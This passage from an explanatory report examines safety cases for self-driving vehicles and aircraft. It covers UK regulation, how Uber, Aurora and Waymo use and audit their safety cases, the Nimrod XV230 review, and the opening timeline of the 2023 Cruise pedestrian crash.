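The framework lists what reviewers should look for but rarely specifies how much evidence is enough. TRL acknowledged in version 2.0 that the sites still needed consistent criteria for accepting a case, and proposed that someone independent compare the sites' decisions from time to time. The Guidance Edition stated that automated driving had no standard validation targets and that experts had not agreed on how to measure the accuracy of a simulation. It advised reviewers to be pragmatic. UL 4600 has no numerical pass mark either, but its assessors are supposed to examine the technical substance of a case, whereas a British site may have nobody able to do this.

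The Zenzic framework was kept flexible for several reasons. No known method was recognised by everyone as better than the others. Many companies already have their own risk procedures, and a company arriving from another country would waste time and money rewriting a sound case to fit a British template. Trials also vary so much that one format would be excessive for some and inadequate for others.

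These are good reasons to leave the format open, but they don't explain why there is no common threshold. The sites could let companies organise their documents freely and still agree on a minimum result for the safety driver, on whom most trials depend. For instance, they could require the driver to correct 300 consecutive deliberate faults in time. By the calculation used earlier for road deaths, this would show with 95% confidence that the driver fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. This test would not cover tired drivers or faults nobody thought to test, but it would give a reviewer without technical training something definite to check, and a company would know what to expect at the next site.

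### What the Automated Vehicles Act asks of permanent services

Zenzic's guidance covers only research and development trials. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle in regular use may count as self-driving, and a site owner's acceptance cannot replace that decision.

To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel "safely" and "legally". The Act defines these as travelling to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, and the main claim of a safety case has almost the same wording. The Act also requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes crashes caused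 by drink and distraction.

The Act divides the continuing duties between two roles, which one company may hold together:

- **The authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test.
- **The licensed operator** oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and has to detect problems and respond to them.

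Both need good repute, sound finances and the ability to do the job. In 2022, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland recommended that developers submit a safety case when they apply for authorisation. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. *ANNEX REGULATORY ECOSYSTEM*, a diagram by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, shows one possible arrangement. In it, the manufacturer and the operator each have a safety management system, and safety case reports inform the approval. Monitoring on the road can then lead to changes in the vehicle's design or operation.

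A developer also faces a greater legal risk over its evidence than in a trial. The Act makes it a crime to give regulators false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result. A developer therefore has a strong reason to disclose a failed test, even one that weakens its argument.

The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it said it would allow smaller commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. Waymo announced plans for a service in London, and so did the British company Wayve, in partnership with Uber.

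Pilots that carry passengers can use the Act's separate permit scheme. A permit exempts a service from the laws on taxis, private hire cars and buses for up to five years. It neither certifies that the vehicle passes the self-driving test nor replaces the rules on vehicle construction. If the pilot is still a trial, the code of practice, which calls for a safety case, also applies.

A service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Permit holders have to publish reports on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. Before granting a permit, the government must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the service is likely to affect substantially. A fire brigade can then ask in advance how its crews would move a stopped vehicle, a problem San Francisco's firefighters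 encountered only after robotaxis were on the road.

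## Uber, Aurora and Waymo: how companies have used safety cases

When Uber, Aurora and Waymo began writing safety cases, no American law required one. Uber published the outline of its case after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Aurora later bought Uber's self-driving unit and used a safety case to decide when its trucks could run without a driver. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, has published a method for judging whether its case is good enough.

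### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo in which Uber had installed its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency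 braking. The operator was looking down at her phone until about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, or about 20 metres a second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when the system first detected the woman. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 60 metres to stop from that speed.

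The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against the complacency that tends to develop when people watch a machine that rarely fails. Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, and it had no staff with a safety management background. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

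A safety case for these tests would have included a claim that the operator takes over in time, supported by an assumption that the operator is watching the road. Uber could have checked this assumption, because a camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. If Uber had measured how often operators looked away and set a limit, it would have had a safety performance indicator for the most important assumption in the argument. Writing the case would have shown how much the safety argument depended on these recordings, though it would not have made anyone review them.

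### Uber publishes its goals

Uber stopped its self-driving programme for nine months. On 16 July 2019, it released what it called the industry's first safety case, according to Quartz's *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars*. The top claim was that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads".

The claim had five branches, one for each of the principles that Kenner (2019) had presented for Uber a month earlier in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*. The vehicles should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company should be trustworthy. The last branch made the organisation part of the argument, so it addressed the kind of failure that the NTSB found at Uber.

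Uber let anyone copy and change the framework, and hoped the rest of the industry would adopt it. Quartz wrote that regulators could then, in theory, set benchmarks, such as an acceptable failure rate, and companies would make sure they met them. Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety and a former NHTSA official, said companies could keep certifying their own vehicles, as American car makers already do, without relying on government approval.

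Uber released a set of goals without the evidence for them. Safety engineers criticised this on a mailing list within days. Thomas (2019), in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, wrote that the framework did not come close to addressing the hard questions of how safe is safe enough and what evidence would show it. Kenner's slides had listed "Defining How Safe is Safe" among the industry's unsolved problems, so Uber knew about this gap. Thomas asked Uber to work out one of its hardest goals in full, such as cybersecurity, and wondered why it had not started from the methods of Airbus, Siemens or Boeing.

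Others on the list were less critical. Hunter (2019) pointed out that Uber had only meant to publish the first layers, though he wanted to see the strategies and context that should connect the goals. He also found a conflict in the cybersecurity branch. One goal was to use over-the-air updates to shorten the time attackers have to exploit a weakness, but an update can endanger a vehicle as much as an intrusion can. A reader could find this problem from the goals alone, which is an argument for publishing even an incomplete case. Martin (2019) thought the industry still had a long way to go but Uber was on the right track.

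Uber published its framework more than eight months before the first edition of UL 4600 and did not claim that the framework conformed to the standard. "Anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do," Beuse told Mobility Engineering.

### Aurora's version of the framework

Uber's sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora closed in January 2021. Beuse became Aurora's head of safety, and in August 2021 Aurora released a framework with the same top claim and five principles. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains how Aurora uses it. The examples below come from that paper and from Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025).

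| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is safe in normal driving | It detects pedestrians on and beside the road |
| Fail-safe | The vehicle stays safe when something breaks | It pulls over after a tyre bursts |
| Continuously improving | Aurora finds and fixes anomalies | It investigates when hard braking becomes more frequent |
| Resilient | The vehicle copes with misuse and attacks | It accepts only software that Aurora has signed |
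| Trustworthy | Aurora is fit to run the vehicles | Staff can report a danger without punishment |

The framework is a set of claims from which Aurora assembles a separate safety case for each use. When an operator sits in the truck, the case includes claims about hiring, training and monitoring operators. When there is no operator, Aurora removes those claims and adds others, for instance that the truck can bring itself to a safe stop after a fault. Beuse and Lieu had dealt with the consequences of the Tempe crash, in which the supervision of the test vehicle was the most important gap. UL 4600 excludes such supervision, so they had to write the operator claims without its help.

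Beuse and Lieu also group the claims by how quickly their evidence becomes outdated. Evidence about the product changes with the software, while evidence about the development process lasts longer. Other claims concern daily operations. Each claim needs one owner responsible for completing its evidence, which is hard to arrange when hardware, software and product teams all contribute.

Aurora kept the wording of its claims general so that the framework would last. One claim under "trustworthy" is that Aurora continually reviews the prevailing industry standards and documents how far it follows them. Because the claim names no standard, Aurora can drop one without rewriting its argument, whether that standard is outdated or just inconvenient. An assessor would have to read the list of standards behind the claim, and Aurora's reasons for each decision, to know why a standard was dropped.

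### What it meant to close the safety case

Aurora speaks of "closing" a safety case when it has dealt with every claim. It says staff assess the evidence for each claim and report the status each quarter to the Safety Review Board, a group of the company's senior leaders. If the vehicle passes the test for a requirement, Aurora adds the result to the evidence and closes the claim. If the vehicle fails, the board discusses the risk, and Aurora then removes, reduces or accepts it.

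One hazard for Aurora's trucks is a person lying on a motorway at night. According to the 2025 report, Aurora had never observed anyone lying in a traffic lane on public roads, so it staged such scenes on test tracks, with people in different positions. A truck travelling at 65 miles an hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 106 metres to stop. Aurora gives the range of its long-distance lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, as more than 450 metres. This stated range is more than four times the stopping distance, but someone lying flat is a much smaller target than a car, so Aurora needs results for that posture.

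Suppose the truck detects the person in every position except one. Aurora could improve the software, lower the truck's speed at night or have the board accept the risk because such encounters are rare. Any of these could close the case. A closed case can therefore include failed requirements, and Aurora does not disclose how many its board has accepted or how serious they were.

The same board decides whether to launch. It has to see a completed safety case before the first driverless trip, and it reviews test results, risk assessments and the readiness of the operating procedures. Aurora also weighs business and legal risks in its release process. The chief executive, Chris Urmson, is ultimately accountable for safety. Five outside experts, including a former head of NHTSA, advise the company at monthly meetings.

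Before the launch, Aurora gave investors a percentage called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which tracked how much of the work on the launch claims was complete. Investors could use it to judge whether Aurora was on schedule, but not how safe the system was. The last few per cent might include the hardest claims, and one unsupported claim about braking can matter more than 50 finished claims about paperwork.

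### Driverless trucks since April 2025

Aurora started commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. Beuse (2025) wrote in *Guiding the Industry* that the company had based its decision to launch on the safety case framework and had since closed safety cases for further releases.

Aurora's safety case for these trips did not depend on a person in the cab. Within weeks, the truck maker PACCAR asked for someone to sit in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the observer was not needed for safety. PACCAR had its own reputation and legal position to consider. A developer that is satisfied with its safety case may still have to persuade the vehicle's manufacturer.

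In July 2026, Aurora introduced second-generation hardware on trucks that can run without an observer. 中财网 (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that Aurora served ten driverless routes and had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. PACCAR and Volvo were still reviewing trips without observers. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

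These 440,000 miles are far too few to show how safe the trucks are. At the American rate for all vehicles in 2025, human drivers would cause about 0.005 deaths over the same distance. Even for injuries, the mileage is only a ninth of the event-free distance calculated earlier. The decision to expand therefore rests almost entirely on tests, simulation and engineering analysis, and on the argument that connects them.

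In August 2026, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reported that the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the new rules repealed. Aurora's own framework requires it to tailor a safety case to the new operational design domain instead of relying on its record in Texas.

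### Who has checked Aurora's case

Two outside organisations have examined parts of Aurora's work. In June 2024, Aurora commissioned the German testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system, meaning its processes for finding and controlling risks. The auditors spent two months reading documents and interviewing people, from the chief executive to randomly chosen employees. They concluded that Aurora exceeded the industry's guidance. The audit supports the "trustworthy" branch of Aurora's safety case, but it provides little evidence about whether the truck can detect a person on the road.

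Aurora hired Edge Case, formerly Edge Case Research, in early 2026 to review its safety case more extensively. The review took three months, and Edge Case announced the results in June. The assessors examined the structure of the whole argument and a sample of claims they chose themselves. They measured Aurora's work against several documents, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262, and confirmed that the case was well structured and that Aurora kept it up to date.

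The announcement does not give the size of the sample, which affects how likely the assessors were to find faulty claims. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and the assessors pick 50 at random. If 50 of the 1,000 lack proper evidence, the assessors have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. If only ten do, the chance falls to about 40%. Experienced assessors can do better than chance by concentrating on the claims that matter most for safety. But a good result from a sample is mainly evidence against widespread problems, and one false claim can be enough to cause a fatal crash.

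Aurora paid Edge Case for the review, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case says he does not help select projects or influence reports. That arrangement may work well, but readers have to take it on trust, and an assessor with no such tie would have been more convincing.

### How Waymo judges its own case

Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes the company's approach as a "measuring stick" for judging whether a safety case is sufficient. The top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase from car industry standards.

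Waymo looks at the case from three perspectives. One is a division of hazards into layers:

- Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle's hardware and software, such as a sensor that fails without warning.
- Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, for instance when it turns across the path of a cyclist.
- Operational hazards arise while the service is running. A passenger might open a door into traffic, or a car might stop in front of a fire station.

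Another perspective is time. Before a release, Waymo has to predict the risk from simulation, tests and earlier driving. Afterwards, it compares these predictions with what happens on the road and corrects them for the next release. The remaining perspective is credibility. Waymo checks from the top down whether the sub-claims are enough to support the main goal, and from the bottom up whether each piece of evidence is good enough to support its claim.

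For each type of hazard, Waymo sets acceptance criteria that a release must meet. It looks at several points in the chain of events leading to harm, because counting only crashes would miss some dangers. It also separates minor conflicts from severe ones, and conflicts started by its own vehicle from those started by other road users.

A criterion based only on total crashes can miss an increase in serious ones. Suppose the current software would cause 100 minor crashes and two serious ones over a given distance, and a new version would cause 50 minor crashes and four serious ones. The total falls from 102 to 54, but serious crashes double. The new version would pass a criterion for total crashes but fail a separate one for serious crashes.

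Waymo has published the kinds of criteria it uses but not the thresholds a release must meet, so another developer could adopt its method with much weaker limits. As at Aurora, senior people within the company make the final decision.

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed how Waymo writes claims, identifies evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed the procedures. They compared these procedures with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases, and with a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and found that Waymo met both. The announcement does not mention UL 4600.

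TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo trains and manages the staff who advise its cars remotely in unusual situations. Neither audit established that the cars are acceptably safe. A company can follow a sound procedure for selecting evidence and still set its limit for cyclist collisions too high.

### What Waymo's crash record can support

Waymo, unlike Aurora, has a driverless record long enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers. Its researchers analysed 56.7 million miles that its robotaxis drove with nobody at the wheel up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and the mileage from Waymo's own figures. For the human baseline, they used crash data for similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same areas.

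| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The interval for serious crashes is wide because such crashes are rare. The true reduction could be as small as two-fifths, but the whole interval is above zero, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. These results are good evidence for a claim that the fleet injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance in those places.

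The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would average about 0.62 deaths over 56.7 million miles and would have a 54% chance of causing none. By September 2025, Waymo had passed 127 million driverless miles, less than half of the 272 million death-free miles that the earlier calculation requires. City streets have a different death rate from the national average, so the number of miles required for Waymo's routes is uncertain.

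Like any mileage total, the record mixes many versions of the software and covers only the places where Waymo drove. Human drivers don't report some minor crashes to the police, so the baseline for less serious injuries depends on an estimate of how many go unreported. Waymo's staff did the analysis, though outsiders can check the crashes against the federal reports.

Such figures are a lagging indicator in a safety case. Waymo can use them to check a prediction after a launch and as evidence when it expands, but not to justify the first driverless trip. Critics dispute that an average improvement is enough, and the figures do not settle that question. They also do not measure harm that involves no collision, such as a delay to a fire engine.

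### Citing UL 4600 and being assessed against it

Companies mention UL 4600 far more often than they report an assessment against it. Edge Case Research (2020) listed Aurora, Uber, Baidu, Nissan and others as supporters of the standard. Such support can mean a seat on a committee or a favorable statement, and it does not commit a company to writing a safety case that meets the standard.

Aurora has used UL 4600 as guidance. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) refers to it as a standard that uses the term "safety case". Beuse and Lieu describe how they adapted the standard and where they had to add claims. Aurora's 2025 safety report lists UL 4600 among the standards that apply to self-driving technology but does not state that Aurora conforms to it.

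Edge Case's review is stronger evidence, because an outside firm used UL 4600 as one of its benchmarks. Conformance, however, requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment of the case against the standard's clauses. Edge Case reported the looser finding that Aurora's case was "substantively aligned with industry best practices", and did not announce that Aurora conforms to UL 4600.

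The truck developer Torc (2025) also hired Edge Case for a series of independent assessments. These cover Torc's framework for driverless trucks and whether its evidence is sufficient. The benchmarks Torc named are AVSC practices and the Open Autonomy Safety Case, a template that Edge Case itself developed.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, present the template as a way to build a case that complies with UL 4600. Since UL 4600 asks developers what they have considered but does not supply an argument, many of them need a starting point. The template's top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three lines of argument support it:

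- The organisation has sound processes and a strong safety culture, so readers can trust the rest of the case.
- Engineers have designed and tested the system rigorously against the hazards they identified.
- The company deals properly with hazards that appear only after deployment.

Nobody can prove a low death rate before launch. The template addresses this problem with an approach Wagner and Carlan call "positive trust balance". A company combines test results, careful engineering, feedback from the road and a good safety culture to predict that the risk will be acceptable, then keeps checking the prediction. Wagner and Carlan warn companies against justifying low initial targets by saying that later updates will fix the faults.

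Wagner and Carlan also want the safety case to be "live": software would link each claim to the latest test results, so that when the evidence changes, people can immediately see which claims are affected. At launch, every safety performance indicator should be within its limit, but they admit that confidence in these results is still low because there are few data.

A shared template makes safety cases easier to compare and saves small companies work, but if it omits a topic, every case based on it could omit that topic too. Edge Case is unlikely to notice such an omission when it assesses a case against its own template. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) calls systematic methods for evaluating these cases underdeveloped, so assessors have few alternatives.

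### What outsiders can see

The three companies have made different parts of their work public.

| | Uber, 2019 | Aurora | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Upper levels of its goals | Top four levels of its claims | Method for building and judging the case |
| Evidence | None with the goals | Descriptions of tests, not linked to individual claims | Crash comparisons and research papers |
| Numerical limits for release | Not published | Not published | Not published |
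| Outside review | None announced with the framework | Safety management system in 2024, sampled safety case in 2026 | Safety case procedures in 2025 |

Aurora (2023) says it published the four levels so that partners, customers and the public could understand its confidence. Wagner and Carlan released nine levels of their template, but a template doesn't describe a particular vehicle, so it doesn't reveal anyone's test results.

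Beuse wrote in October 2025 that Aurora had for years been the only company to publish its own safety case framework. By that account, Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox had published none. Some companies publish a voluntary safety self-assessment, a report on 12 topics that NHTSA suggests. Examples are Aurora's 2025 report and Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). These reports describe what a company does about each topic, but NHTSA does not ask for an argument connecting the topics.

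In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) examined what manufacturers disclose. The researchers, some of whom work for the truck maker MAN and for TÜV SÜD, found that public reports often only imply a line of argument. Aurora's published framework has a visible structure, but Loba and colleagues note that it provides no evidence for its claims. They also found that a company's own staff often rely on unwritten knowledge to understand an argument, so they want every safety case to include a part that explains the company's terms, the vehicle and its operation to outsiders.

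Even a company's business partners may see little of its safety case. Uber, which published the first framework, no longer develops self-driving cars and instead offers other companies' vehicles through its app. Uber (2025) encourages these partners to write a safety case but does not require one. A partner submits a safety plan that can summarise its case, meets Uber's safety team, demonstrates the service and then reports safety figures every month. Uber may examine selected claims but does not verify the evidence behind them because, it says, partners know their own operations best. It relies mostly on their assurances and asks them to certify that their vehicles are safe enough.

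Developers have understandable reasons for keeping a full safety case private. A full case contains design details competitors could copy and weaknesses attackers could exploit, and lawyers could quote an admitted risk in court. Beuse and Lieu add that a case may refer to thousands of pieces of evidence that mean little without explanation. They oppose a legal duty to write a safety case because they fear companies would write it to satisfy an inspector instead of examining their own work. Yet they believe every company building this technology should openly share its safety case, though Aurora has not published its own in full.

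Critics can reply that outsiders cannot find mistakes in an argument they have never seen. Hunter found a conflict in Uber's goals within a week of their release, and he might have found more if he had seen the evidence. Wagner and Carlan write that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic accounts of risk, and that safety should be a condition for deployment rather than a competitive advantage.

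Beuse and Lieu propose a report that explains the main claims and puts the important evidence in context. It would be more useful if it also included the limits for release, the measured results, the risks that the company had accepted and the assessor's findings. For example, Aurora's 2025 report explains why a rise in hard braking would prompt an investigation, but gives neither the usual rate nor the increase that would count as a warning. Publishing those two numbers would reveal very little about the truck's design. A company could also still do what Thomas requested in 2019, which was to choose one difficult goal that involves no trade secrets and publish the whole argument for it, down to the test results.

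## Nimrod and Cruise: two accidents that tested the practice

Outsiders rarely see a complete safety case, but a serious accident can lead to one being examined publicly. After the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review examined its safety case in detail. Investigators also studied the 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, but they explained the car's behaviour without examining the safety argument for the car.

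### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand Province when it caught fire after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic extinguishing system. All 14 people on board died.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in an enclosed bay and ignited on a hot-air duct (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

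Engineers had created this hazard in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit to the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this rupture should have been a "wake up call".

### Hazard H73

Regulations had required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the last. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work finished in 2005, the year before the accident.

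BAE Systems listed the fire hazard from the duct as H73 but did not assess it properly. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning it had not shown that the risk was under control, and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and H73 was in both.

The project team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". Even a catastrophic hazard can seem tolerable if engineers believe it will almost never happen, and the team's former leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", according to Army Technology. He said they should have graded it higher, which would have required further action.

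Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if the fleet averaged one such fire every 30 years, it would still have about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of going 30 years without one. The aircraft had also changed: it was older, it had had permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time, and the RAF had begun to use it much more heavily.

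A diagram could easily have hidden the problem. In the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) passed on a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York. Kelly had seen Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams with the goal "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" that simply referred readers to the hazard log. Readers of such a diagram for the Nimrod would have had to open the log to see that the goal was false.

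### How three organisations let it through

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports; Haddon-Cave said it did so during a PowerPoint session.

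The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. They might have known about leaks that did not appear in the design documents.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". An obvious question was how many hazards were still open. Three organisations had nominally examined the case, but each relied on the others, so their checks offered little more protection than a single check would have.

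### From "safety case" to "risk case"

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. He thought military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety", but he recommended that the ministry keep the method, and in 2017 he called it invaluable. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* gives only part of his conclusion when it cites his review for the view that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident.

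He recommended these changes:

- The ministry should call the document a "Risk Case", so that authors think about managing risk instead of assuming safety.
- Its own staff should write the document, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the aircraft.
- Each type of aircraft should have one short case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The case should be easy to understand and in proportion to the risks.

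Haddon-Cave proposed a new definition along with the new name. The ministry's standard had defined a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe". He wanted "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, which requires the author to discuss the risks that remain.

In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. Many of his criticisms were not new. Only a few years before the military made similar mistakes, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard about overlong safety cases, outside consultants who wrote them, and auditors who followed paper trails without checking the work on the ground.

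### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases are prone to confirmation bias even when people write them carefully. The writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe, then look for evidence to support it. Honest writers may still explain away a leak that an investigator with no stake in the answer would follow up.

Leveson set out the argument on an engineers' mailing list, in a thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. She wrote that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. Unless someone finds a way to combat that bias, she expects individual arguments to be less effective than prescriptive rules based on past accidents. She also thinks safety cases demand more expertise than regulators can realistically have.

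*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match those of Haddon-Cave, who complained that safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies". The rating of H73 fits this description, since the team judged a fire improbable while everyone assumed that the aircraft was safe. But the Nimrod is not a clean test of her theory, because no psychological explanation is needed for BAE Systems concealing the open hazards or QinetiQ not reading the reports.

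Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

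It is harder to establish whether prescriptive rules would do better. Ladkin (2014), a professor at Bielefeld University, asked on the mailing list why the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't also suffer badly from confirmation bias. One reason may be that specific rules leave less room for it. If a rule forbids fuel couplings in the same bay as a hot duct, an inspector can check by looking inside the bay, without judging whether a fire is improbable.

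But regulators can write such a rule only for a hazard they know about. They had decades of experience with fuel and hot pipes, but they have far less with learned driving software. Leveson's alternative would therefore have suited the Nimrod better than it suits a robotaxi.

Accident statistics do not settle the matter. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes a claim from Leveson's main paper on the subject that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, and calls it a "bold statement". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation, so a comparison between industries cannot isolate the effect of safety cases. The fall in British offshore accidents that supporters cite does not isolate that effect either.

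### Looking for evidence against the claim

One remedy is to make authors search for reasons a claim might be false. Rushby's 2015 report for SRI, a research institute, covers defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands only until someone finds a good enough reason against it. The claim for H73 was that fuel would almost never ignite on the duct. Someone trying to defeat it would ask how fuel could enter the bay, look up past leaks, examine the refuelling system and inspect an old aircraft. The author would then have to answer each objection with evidence or record it as an open doubt.

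A team can also do this badly by raising only objections it knows it can answer, so it helps to have a separate assessor with no stake in the launch date. A summary of the mailing-list debate suggests that a written argument may increase confirmation bias, so safety cases increase the need for "strong adversarial review".

The Nimrod project had separate authors and assessors, but the separation achieved nothing. As well as independence, an assessor needs time to read the evidence, access to the people who run the system and the power to withhold approval. Kelly observed that projects often lack people with the skill to challenge a safety case rather than write one. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be written in-house, which makes an outside challenge even more important, because the staff who know a system best often want to keep using it.

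The last remedy is to reopen the case when something unexpected happens in service. The duct on XV227 ruptured while the Nimrod's case was still unfinished. A rule that any duct failure or fuel leak reopened the related hazards would have required the project team to look at H73 again. Such a rule still depends on people willing to change their minds, because a team convinced that the aircraft is safe can review the new evidence and leave the rating unchanged.

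### Nine seconds in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her own signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

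The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with the authorities, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a Californian regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the reports' timelines. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
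|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car sends its braking command | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
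| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Both firms worked on Cruise's behalf. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the most favourable picture possible.

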